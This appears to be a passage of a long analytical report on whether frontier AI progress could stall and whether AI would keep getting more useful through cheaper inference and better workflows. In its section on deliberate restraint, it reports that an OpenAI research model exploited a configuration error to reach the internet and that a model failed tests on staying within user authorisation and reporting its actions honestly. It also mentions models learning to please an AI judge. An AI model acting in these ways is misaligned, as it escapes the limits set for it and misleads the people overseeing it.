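In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The paper came out in February 2026, so those years mostly predate the agents that customers now spend so much on. Executives who used AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If everyone at a firm used it that much in a 40-hour week, and was 25 percent more productive during those hours, the firm's output would rise by 0.9 percent. Doubling the benefit to 50 percent would add another 0.9 percentage points. Few executives could notice a change of that size among everything else that affects a firm's output over three years.

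The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the following three years, or a little under 0.5 percent a year. That gain would be welcome, but it would be hard to trace to AI using national statistics alone, because recessions and changes in who is working can move productivity by more than that in a year.

AI's share of the economy is also still small. Mint gives the world's total output last year as $118 trillion, or about $29.5 trillion a quarter. The $27 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earned in the third quarter is less than a tenth of one percent of that. Even if users' benefit, after subtracting the price, were twice what they paid, it would be below 0.2 percent of world output. The official figures for total productivity would look almost the same whether those users were getting five times as much value as a year ago or AI had stopped improving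 altogether in the summer.

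## What could stop the best models from improving?

Developers improve their best models with more computing power, more or better training data, and better methods, all of which take money. Any of these could run short, and developers or governments could also decide to stop. Most shortages would slow progress without ending it, because of the way returns to computing power diminish.

### Diminishing returns to computing power

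In the scaling law introduced earlier, L = a·C^(−b), a model's prediction error L falls as its training compute C grows. If a developer multiplies C by some factor k, the new error is a fixed fraction of the old one:

L(kC) / L(C) = k^(−b)

Cutting the error by a given proportion takes the same multiple of computing power, whatever the starting amount. If b is 0.05, halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

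The pace of improvement therefore depends on how fast C grows, not on how large it already is. With b at 0.05, the formula gives:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly fall in error | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 7.2% | 9 years |
| 2.3-fold | 4.1% | 17 years |
| 1.3-fold | 1.3% | 53 years |
| None | 0% | Never |

The first row is close to the actual pace since 2010. If computing power grows more slowly, the gains slow too, but they end only if that growth ends. Even the last row is too pessimistic, because better methods can lower the error without more computing power.

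The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". They have held while models grew by a factor of about a million, but nobody has proved that they will hold for larger models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, found little public evidence that they had broken down. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, beat GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as Epoch AI expected from its extra computing power. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 anyway, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of scaling that works technically without bringing a proportionate economic return.

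### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI expects the computing power of the largest training runs to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when they would use about 1,000 times as much as in 2025. A single run would then need about 10 gigawatts of electricity, up from a little over 100 megawatts. Only the largest power plants generate that much. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts and think energy will probably not hold back training this decade. Developers can spread a run across several sites and build their own gas plants or solar farms with batteries. Epoch AI concedes that runs of more than a few gigawatts may still be too hard to organise by 2030. In that case, computing power would keep growing as chips became more efficient, but more slowly.

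The supply of chips could limit training runs even sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. Those runs used only about 2.5 percent of the stock in 2025, so they can outgrow it for a while, but their share nearly doubles each year. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips. On these figures, the largest run would need 10 percent of the stock by late 2027 and 40 percent by late 2029. After that it could grow only as fast as the stock, as in the second row of the table.

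This is a rough calculation. The limit would come sooner because a company also needs chips to serve its customers, and later if chip production sped up. Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, ten times more than the current trend requires.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on A·C, where C is training compute and A measures how much more a developer gets out of it thanks to better algorithms. Researchers find those algorithms by running experiments, which use computing power of their own, E:

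dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ describes how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. All sustained growth in the model therefore comes from growth in computing power, so if computing power grew half as fast, progress would eventually be half as fast too. If time horizons now double every four months, they would then double every eight.

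Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent success seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. These dates are probably too late, since the researchers assumed that horizons would otherwise double every seven months, and they have grown faster since.

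The evidence for strict proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large versions of two open-weight model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose with computing power roughly as the model predicts. They don't treat the result as decisive, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest versions. The recent speed-up in METR's series is also hard to explain with this model unless growth in computing power sped up too. The model also assumes that AI will not become so good at research that progress stops depending on computing power, an assumption many people in the industry would dispute.

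In the model, algorithms keep improving even if computing power stops growing. If algorithms had been getting 3.5 times more efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and β is 1, then with E frozen, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of the same multiple. After four years, algorithms are about 6 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 150 times. That slowdown is severe and could easily look like a plateau on a noisy chart, even though AI models are still improving.

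### Training data

Developers have a limited supply of human-written text to train on. Epoch AI estimates the public stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, so developers could plausibly use up the stock before 2027. Bengio and colleagues count only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and write that some training sets are already close to that size.

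Running out of text would create an input wall, because a larger pretraining run yields less without new text. Images, video and sound could enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI. At the recent growth rate of training sets, a tenfold increase would last a little over two years. The added data may also be less useful than its size suggests, since a model learns less from a frame of video than from a paragraph of text.

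Synthetic data is the more important substitute, at least in mathematics and programming, where developers can train the next model on solutions that a computer has checked. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek started with tens of millions of tokens of human data for its R1 reasoning model and generated trillions of tokens from them. But if nobody can check the answers, a model that trains on its own output can learn its own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues warn that these mistakes can compound over successive generations until the model collapses.

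A shortage of text should therefore slow pretraining from about 2027, and possibly sooner, since the AI100 panel says good new data is already running short. The shortage would slow progress much less in programming than in fields such as strategic planning or creative writing, where answers are hard to check.

### Money

Epoch AI regards investment as the largest uncertainty in its forecast. The cost of training a leading model has grown two- to threefold a year, and on that trend the hardware for the largest runs of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. In 2025, companies had already planned enough spending to continue the trend until at least 2028. But investors can change these plans quickly, and they can lose faith in AI even if the models are improving on schedule.

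Epoch AI projected that AI companies' revenue would grow about threefold a year, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a next-generation training run at $1 billion to $10 billion, so the money from the offering alone would pay for at least eight such runs, though Anthropic also has to pay for experiments, staff and service to its customers.

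If developers froze their training budgets, progress would continue, because chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year (third row of the table) and better methods would add to that. But if budgets fell by half, cheaper chips alone would take 2.6 years to restore the lost computing power, and if they fell by 90 percent, almost nine years. Better methods would shorten the wait, but researchers would also have less money for the experiments that produce them.

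If investment fell in a crash, companies could still use the chips they had already bought, so training runs would not immediately shrink. The more likely danger is that companies would use those chips to serve paying customers instead of training larger models, which could keep the best models at roughly the same level for several years.

### New methods

Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, though Bengio and colleagues note that the true figure could be anywhere from two to six. If methods improve threefold a year and computing power grows 4.5-fold, effective computing power grows 13.5-fold. If methods stopped improving, it would still grow 4.5-fold. Under a power law, progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, so it would continue at 58 percent of its former rate.

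Researchers could fail to find new methods because the easy ones are gone, or because too many of them work on the same ideas. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for the second problem in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly papers were spread across the most distinctive keywords from each abstract, using the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every keyword received equal attention and close to 1 if a few received nearly all of it. The coefficient had stayed flat for decades but rose from 0.26 in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, to 0.33 in 2025. More than half of the researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI.

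Lu and colleagues also counted each established noun in the abstracts as an idea. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas grew towards a new ceiling and then fell below it. The fall was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. They worry that when a field converges on one successful approach, it loses the variety of ideas that researchers would have used to build the next one.

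This evidence is about research, not how well models perform. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim about language models. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, adds that researchers can develop a new method while using familiar words, and that the data omit much of the unpublished work inside companies, where much frontier research now takes place. Attention also narrowed in the same years that language models improved fastest. Concentration may even help developers get more out of an approach that works, and cause problems only later, when they need a different one.

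Nobody can predict when new ideas will run short, just as few outsiders foresaw how much reasoning models would help. AI could also do more of the work of finding new ideas. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot survey about whether AI might soon compress six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, into two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a 20 percent chance, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave it 8 percent.

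### Reinforcement learning and answers that nobody can check

Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL) and from giving models more time to reason. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning was about to become very expensive. He compared the two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

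Developers could accept such poor returns because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. If it uses 1 percent as much computing power as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total used for training by only 9 percent. But once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. xAI seemed to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add little to the total.

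Developers could then continue to buy better results with inference compute, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. Ord calls this moderate evidence that even hourly costs rise as tasks get longer. He cautions that METR only estimated OpenAI's prices, and that its estimates may be several times too high.

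Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but disputes how long the high costs last. The cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For instance, reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, which cut the cost to about a third. If o3's $350 fell at the same yearly rate, the same work would cost $35 to $70 after a year.

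Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the charts have few data points. In another, much smaller experiment, a better training algorithm more than doubled the return on extra reinforcement learning. OpenAI had little reason to make its early training efficient when that training was such a small part of the total cost.

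The reply is stronger on price than on how fast the best models improve. Ord could be right that each new record will cost more to set, even if last year's record quickly becomes cheap to match. The records of 2026 don't count against his forecast either, because he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*.

A separate limit is that reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers. Bengio and colleagues report that most evidence that reasoning techniques work comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about whether the gains will spread. In fields without checkable answers, a developer can use another model as the judge, but the model being trained may then just learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that the problem already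 exists.

If gains from reinforcement learning never carry over from one kind of work to another, progress will become more uneven. Models could keep getting better at programming for years while their legal judgement, for example, barely improved. The best models would plateau at some kinds of work but still improve overall.

### Deliberate restraint

Developers could also stop by choice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to do this and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports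 that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, once the company had cut off internet access and fixed flaws in its defences. The pause therefore lasted weeks at most, too short to be visible on charts of model capability.

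OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). The company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers both decisions. Customers had to wait, but OpenAI kept developing better models in the meantime.

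Anthropic's latest decision goes further because it delays training itself. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wants stronger safeguards first and has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. It may wait longer if it is not satisfied with the safeguards in January. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

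At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-week delay sets progress back by at most 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single leading model's score. If a competitor continues, the best model in the world still improves on schedule but comes from another company.

Legislation could have a larger effect. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, lists Amodei's proposals to Congress, which include government authority to block training and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. If a generation of models normally takes six months and the full pause were added to that, progress would slow by between a quarter and a third but would not stop. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a ceiling, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers could raise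 those limits only after proving their safeguards.

None of this was law by early December. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to impose costs that only large companies can afford. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also name competition with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic's own strategy is another obstacle. The company wants to set an example for its rivals to copy, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that it draws them into a race by racing towards superintelligence itself.

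If developers held back releases but kept training, progress would only appear to stall. This could happen. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

### Which causes could produce a plateau alone

Progress could become too small to measure without stopping. The uncertainty range for a leading model's score on Epoch's index is 3 to 7 points wide. If the pace of improvement fell from 14 points a year to between 3 and 7, a drop of between half and four-fifths, a year of progress would be hard to detect.

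Restraint could by itself stop the best models from improving, provided that it binds every leading developer in every country and covers internal models as well as releases. So could a collapse in funding so deep that nobody pays for larger training runs. Either could happen within months even if scaling laws continued to hold, but restraint of that kind has no legal basis yet, and investors are providing more money than before. A war or disaster that cut off the supply of chips could have the same effect, though it would also damage the systems already in use.

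Several technical problems would probably have to occur together to stop the best models from improving. A shortage of chips or power might halve the growth of computing power, which is a borderline case, and developers would still have better methods. If text ran short, they could still use reinforcement learning, which would produce gains in programming and mathematics even if it stayed confined to checkable tasks. If new methods ran out, they could still add computing power. The most plausible technical route to a plateau is that good text runs out, further reinforcement learning becomes too expensive even where it works, and nobody finds a replacement for either. Developers and investors would then have little reason to spend money on more computing power.

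## Would AI still become more useful if the best models stopped improving?

AI would very probably keep becoming more useful for some years if the best models stopped improving today. Users gain more from AI when a model costs less to run, succeeds more often, or produces work that takes less time to check. None of these improvements requires a more capable model, but each has a limit, so together they can't extend progress indefinitely.

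If nobody ever trained a model more capable than today's best, developers could still train new models that match it at a lower cost. If nobody trained any new models at all, customers would have only those already on sale. The difference between these two cases matters most for prices.

### How fast prices have fallen

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated how quickly the price of the cheapest language model to reach a given benchmark score was falling. Across six benchmarks, the price per token fell by a median factor of 50 a year, with individual trends ranging from 9 to 900. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88 percent and cost 18 cents per million.

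The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task if newer models use more tokens to do it. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included them and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. It found that, among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The decline was considerably slower when all models were included. It also varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

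Epoch AI revisited the question in September 2026, this time counting tokens, and estimated that the cost falls 13-fold each year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, gives an example from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. OpenAI's o3 answered 81 percent of the questions correctly at about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question.

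The cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. It falls by about 66 percent a quarter when the level is new and by 32 percent a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold over a full year. If the best models stopped improving, no new capabilities would enter the early phase of rapid cost decline, so the 13-fold average would probably fall towards the lower rate within a couple of years.

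Other estimates are far lower. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that, with capability held constant statistically, the list price of a token across the whole market fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a fall of 47 percent a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (36 percent a year).

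| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token at a given score, without reasoning models | To early 2025 | 50-fold (9 to 900) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cheapest cost of reaching a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
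| Du | Price per token within a tier of the market | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Typical list price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Cannot tell |

Much of the disagreement is about whose price to measure. The higher estimates are for a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's is for the market as a whole. The cheapest adequate model's price is the right measure for judging usefulness, because it shows what a user could save. But developers may train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a test may not match it at work. A five- to tenfold fall in price each year is a reasonable estimate for work that resembles the benchmarks, but the fall is probably slower for work that is harder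 to test.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, and an earlier version of the paper reported a decline. The November version withdraws that result because the data cannot show whether the price fell or rose. One estimate ranges from a fall of 46 percent a year to a more than fourfold increase. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The price per task may not have fallen recently, but this evidence does not support that conclusion, and Zhu says it cannot test Epoch AI's estimate either.

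### New models, better chips and subsidies

Nearly all of the recent price decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Zhu found that models already on sale became only 7 percent cheaper a year. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Prices could therefore fall much more slowly if developers stopped releasing new models of any kind. But several of the cheap 2025 models were small versions of more capable ones, and developers could keep making such versions even if the best models stopped improving.

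One way to make small models is distillation, which trains them to imitate larger ones. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* also credits quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that they need less memory. A provider can quantise an existing model without training a new one, though the model may lose some accuracy.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from changes in profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They removed the effect of cheaper chips from the decline in open-weight prices and attributed the remaining threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. They define algorithms broadly, including distillation and better training data.

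*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the cost of a given capability would fall about fourfold a year, even if profit margins didn't shrink. If only chips improved, it would fall 1.4-fold a year. The actual rate would probably be in between, since researchers would eventually run out of ways to shrink a model without making it worse.

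Higher demand could instead push prices up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, which would fit a shortage, but the period is too short to establish one. Competition seems to have strengthened since then. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. Supply is also growing faster than the computing power behind it. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

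Subsidies are another reason for caution, because investors are covering some of OpenAI's losses. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that thinner profit margins explained the fall in prices up to early 2025, but could not rule out that they contributed. If prices covered only half the cost of serving customers, ending the subsidy would double them. If costs then fell fivefold a year, prices would return to their old level in about five months; if only better chips lowered costs, it would take two years. Ending a subsidy would therefore delay the gains from cheaper AI but not remove them.

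### More computing power for each task

A fixed model can often do better with more inference compute, though how much better depends on the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested an agent on five programming tasks at different levels of thinking effort. On one task, the agent succeeded 47 percent of the time with low effort and 99 percent with high effort. On most of the others, it almost always succeeded regardless of effort, so more effort raised the cost with little benefit.

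Developers have already used this method heavily. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference, so some of the apparent improvement in models came from larger budgets. The cost of achieving a given score fell, but the cost of running the best models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

If the best models stopped improving, cheaper inference would let ordinary users afford the larger inference budget too. If the price fell fivefold each year, a customer could buy 100 times as much inference for the same money after about three years. In the o1 chart that Ord analysed, an increase of that size roughly quadrupled the score on a mathematics test. Few kinds of work would benefit that much, because a model can't learn what a client wants or how a firm's software works by thinking longer.

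Running the model several times and keeping the best result has a similar limit. GPT-5 always completed about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours and never completed another third. Suppose that it succeeded half the time on the rest, and that a free automatic check could recognise a good result. A single attempt would succeed on 50 percent of all the tasks and two attempts on 58 percent. Unlimited attempts could not get past 67 percent, because the model would still fail the third it never completed.

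### Better tools and workflows

People can also learn to get more out of the same model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. For the programming agent above, a better description of the task worked as well as more thinking. When the agent received a structured brief instead of the original bug report, its success rate on the task it had often failed rose to nearly 100 percent.

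In a larger example, Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of ordinary programming agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). The agents checked their work by proof or computation where they could, and a fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks, the agents had produced a large body of notes, draft papers and formal proofs in optimisation and physical science. The researchers' earlier, more elaborate tools had not achieved this.

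Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for almost two months. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that models could do such work before the two researchers noticed. This is good evidence that users had not yet found everything existing models could do, but it doesn't show how much the work is worth. The agents produced the work faster than the researchers could check it, and a full review would take months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

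Checking AI output is a common bottleneck. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, in which 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Better automatic tests, formal proofs and clearer records of what an agent did could all reduce the time spent checking, even if the model stayed the same.

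### Specialised training and cheaper rivals

A firm can train an existing model further on its own contracts, code or customer records. The resulting model may do that firm's work better than the best general model does, even if it scores lower on average across broad tests. This can happen during a capability plateau, because a plateau concerns performance on broad tests. A model that became more capable only at processing one insurer's claims would not end it.

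The best evidence for such gains is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in mathematics and programming depended much less on higher inference spending than progress on science questions did. They suggest reinforcement learning as a possible reason, and developers could continue this training in fields with checkable answers. However, these results come from new general models rather than models a firm adapted to its own work, so we can't tell from them how much a typical firm would gain.

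Cheaper models would also catch up with the best. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip, it put the lag at a year or less at the end of 2025. If the best models stopped improving and open ones kept up their recent pace, customers could download a model as good as today's best in about four months and run one at home within a year or so. Even if the price stayed the same, a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company would benefit, because it could run the model on its own computers.

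The small models might not fully match the larger ones, though. A model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, and a small model that matches a larger one on a benchmark may still do worse on unusual requests.

### A worked example

A single task shows how these improvements combine. The figures are illustrative. The task costs $50 by hand, and a model succeeds at it 60 percent of the time. Checking the result costs $15, and a person redoes the failures by hand. The expected cost with AI, apart from the price of running the model, is:

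15 + 0.4 × 50 = $35

If running the model costs $20, the total is $55 and AI is not worth using. At $5 the total is $40, so the user saves $10.

Suppose a better workflow cuts the cost of checking to $10 and raises the success rate to 80 percent. The total cost falls to $5 + $10 + 0.2 × $50, or $25. The saving grows from $10 to $25 with the same model at the same price.

In this example, each percentage point added to the chance of success saves 50 cents of expected rework, so spending an extra dollar on inference is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than two points. As inference gets cheaper, a dollar buys more of it, so the extra spending becomes worthwhile for more tasks.

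Lower prices alone soon stop making much difference. Even if the model were free, the user would still pay $35 for checking and rework, so the saving would be at most $15. The table starts from a price of $20 and assumes the workflow stays the same. In one column the price falls fivefold a year, and in the other it halves every two years, as it might if only chips improved.

| Years from now | Saving if the price falls fivefold a year | Saving if the price halves every two years |
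|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | $11.00 | $0.86 |
| 2 | $14.20 | $5.00 |
| 3 | $14.84 | $7.93 |
| 5 | $14.99 | $11.46 |
| 10 | $15.00 | $14.38 |

With the rapid decline, almost all of the gain arrives within two years. After that, the saving can grow by only about 1 percent more in total. If every task in the economy were like this one and nothing else improved, that would meet the definition of a complete halt. With the slow decline, the gains are smaller at first but continue for a decade. Rapidly falling prices therefore benefit users but exhaust this source of improvement sooner.

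### Getting existing models into use

Many firms still use AI little or not at all. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and others argue that existing models would transform office work even if development ended. Their argument is mostly about wider adoption, which would increase the value people get from AI without improving the tools.

The claim is plausible for work that a person can check quickly, but less so for whole jobs. The agents failed often on the Remote Labor Index, and wider adoption would not have changed that. Even the newest models fall short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. If models stopped at this level, offices could change a great deal and still need people to plan the work, supply missing information and take responsibility for the result.

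Diffusion can also make AI more useful indirectly, by producing new methods and tools that later customers can adopt. A thousand law firms trying the same model will discover more good ways to use it than ten will, and a larger market gives software companies more reason to build tools.

### What happened to other technologies

Passenger aircraft are the closest comparison, since their speed, the most obvious measure of their capability, stopped improving. The Boeing 707, introduced in 1958, cruised at about the same speed as a modern airliner. Concorde flew roughly twice as fast from 1976 to 2003 but was too expensive for most travellers. But new airliners use around 40 percent less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of about 1970, and American fares have roughly halved after inflation since the late 1970s. The risk of dying on a flight has fallen by well over 90 percent.

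These gains made flying much more useful, but most of them were slow. A 40 percent cut in fuel use over 50 years is about 1 percent a year, and halving fares over 45 years is about 1.5 percent a year. At either rate, the change over three years would be less than 5 percent. If AI improved as slowly as aircraft did after 1960, a strict observer could call it a complete halt. Technology was also not the only reason fares fell, because deregulation in 1978 let American airlines compete on price.

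Computer processors did much better. Their clock speeds, which measure how many steps a processor can take each second, rose for decades but levelled off around 2005 because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processors and to designs that did more work in each step. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that between 2004 and 2013 the price of Intel's processors fell 42 percent a year while their performance rose 29 percent a year. These figures may partly count the same improvement, because economists often adjust computer prices for performance. Because chips kept becoming more capable overall, this history is closer to an input wall than to a capability plateau. It supports the view that engineers can find another way to improve a technology when one stops working, but it is weaker evidence about what happens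 if they all stop working.

Factories took decades to reorganise work around electric motors. Around 1900, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David argued that the large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. American factories did this on a large scale only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Motors also improved during that time, but new factory layouts mattered more. Firms that now add AI to an old procedure may be making the same mistake as the early buyers of motors.

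Personal computers are a weaker precedent. Goldman Sachs estimates that productivity gains from PCs took eight years to appear. But PCs improved enormously in those years, so we can't tell how much firms would have gained from the first machines alone. The estimate is better evidence that low productivity figures today don't rule out large gains from AI later.

Epoch AI's comparisons, listed by Pplware, show the price of AI falling by a factor of 13 a year, against 1.84 for DNA sequencing, 1.51 for computing, 1.16 for lithium-ion batteries and 1.05 for electricity. The AI series covers only three years, though, while the others cover decades. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing figures end in 2001 and the electricity figures in 1973. At these rates, AI's price falls as much in three years as computing's did in about 19. AI could therefore see in a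 few years the kind of price drop that took other technologies a generation, and then slow down.

### When the gains would run out

The improvements would end at different times. For tasks that a person has to check, falling prices could lose most of their effect within two or three years. Workflows could improve for longer, perhaps a decade or more if offices take as long to reorganise as factories did. But a workflow can only work around a model's weaknesses, so if no arrangement of tools lets the model do a job, a person will still have to do it.

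Very cheap inference would also open up work that isn't worth a person's time today. A small shop could have a model compare every invoice with every delivery, or a charity could translate all its letters into 30 languages. A job worth ten cents that needs no human check becomes worthwhile once running the model costs less than that. Another tenfold fall in price would bring in jobs worth one cent. Such jobs would keep making AI more useful after price had stopped mattering for expensive work, but because each new job is worth less, each further fall in price would have to bring in many more of them to add the same value.

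If the best models plateaued, AI should therefore still improve for users for several years, provided that developers keep making cheaper models and firms keep learning how to use them. Both depend on money, so if the plateau caused investors to abandon AI, developers might cancel small models and tools along with the large models, and could impose overdue price increases at the same time. Customers could still use open-weight models, which would remain available even if the companies that trained them closed.

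## How likely is a complete halt in useful improvement?

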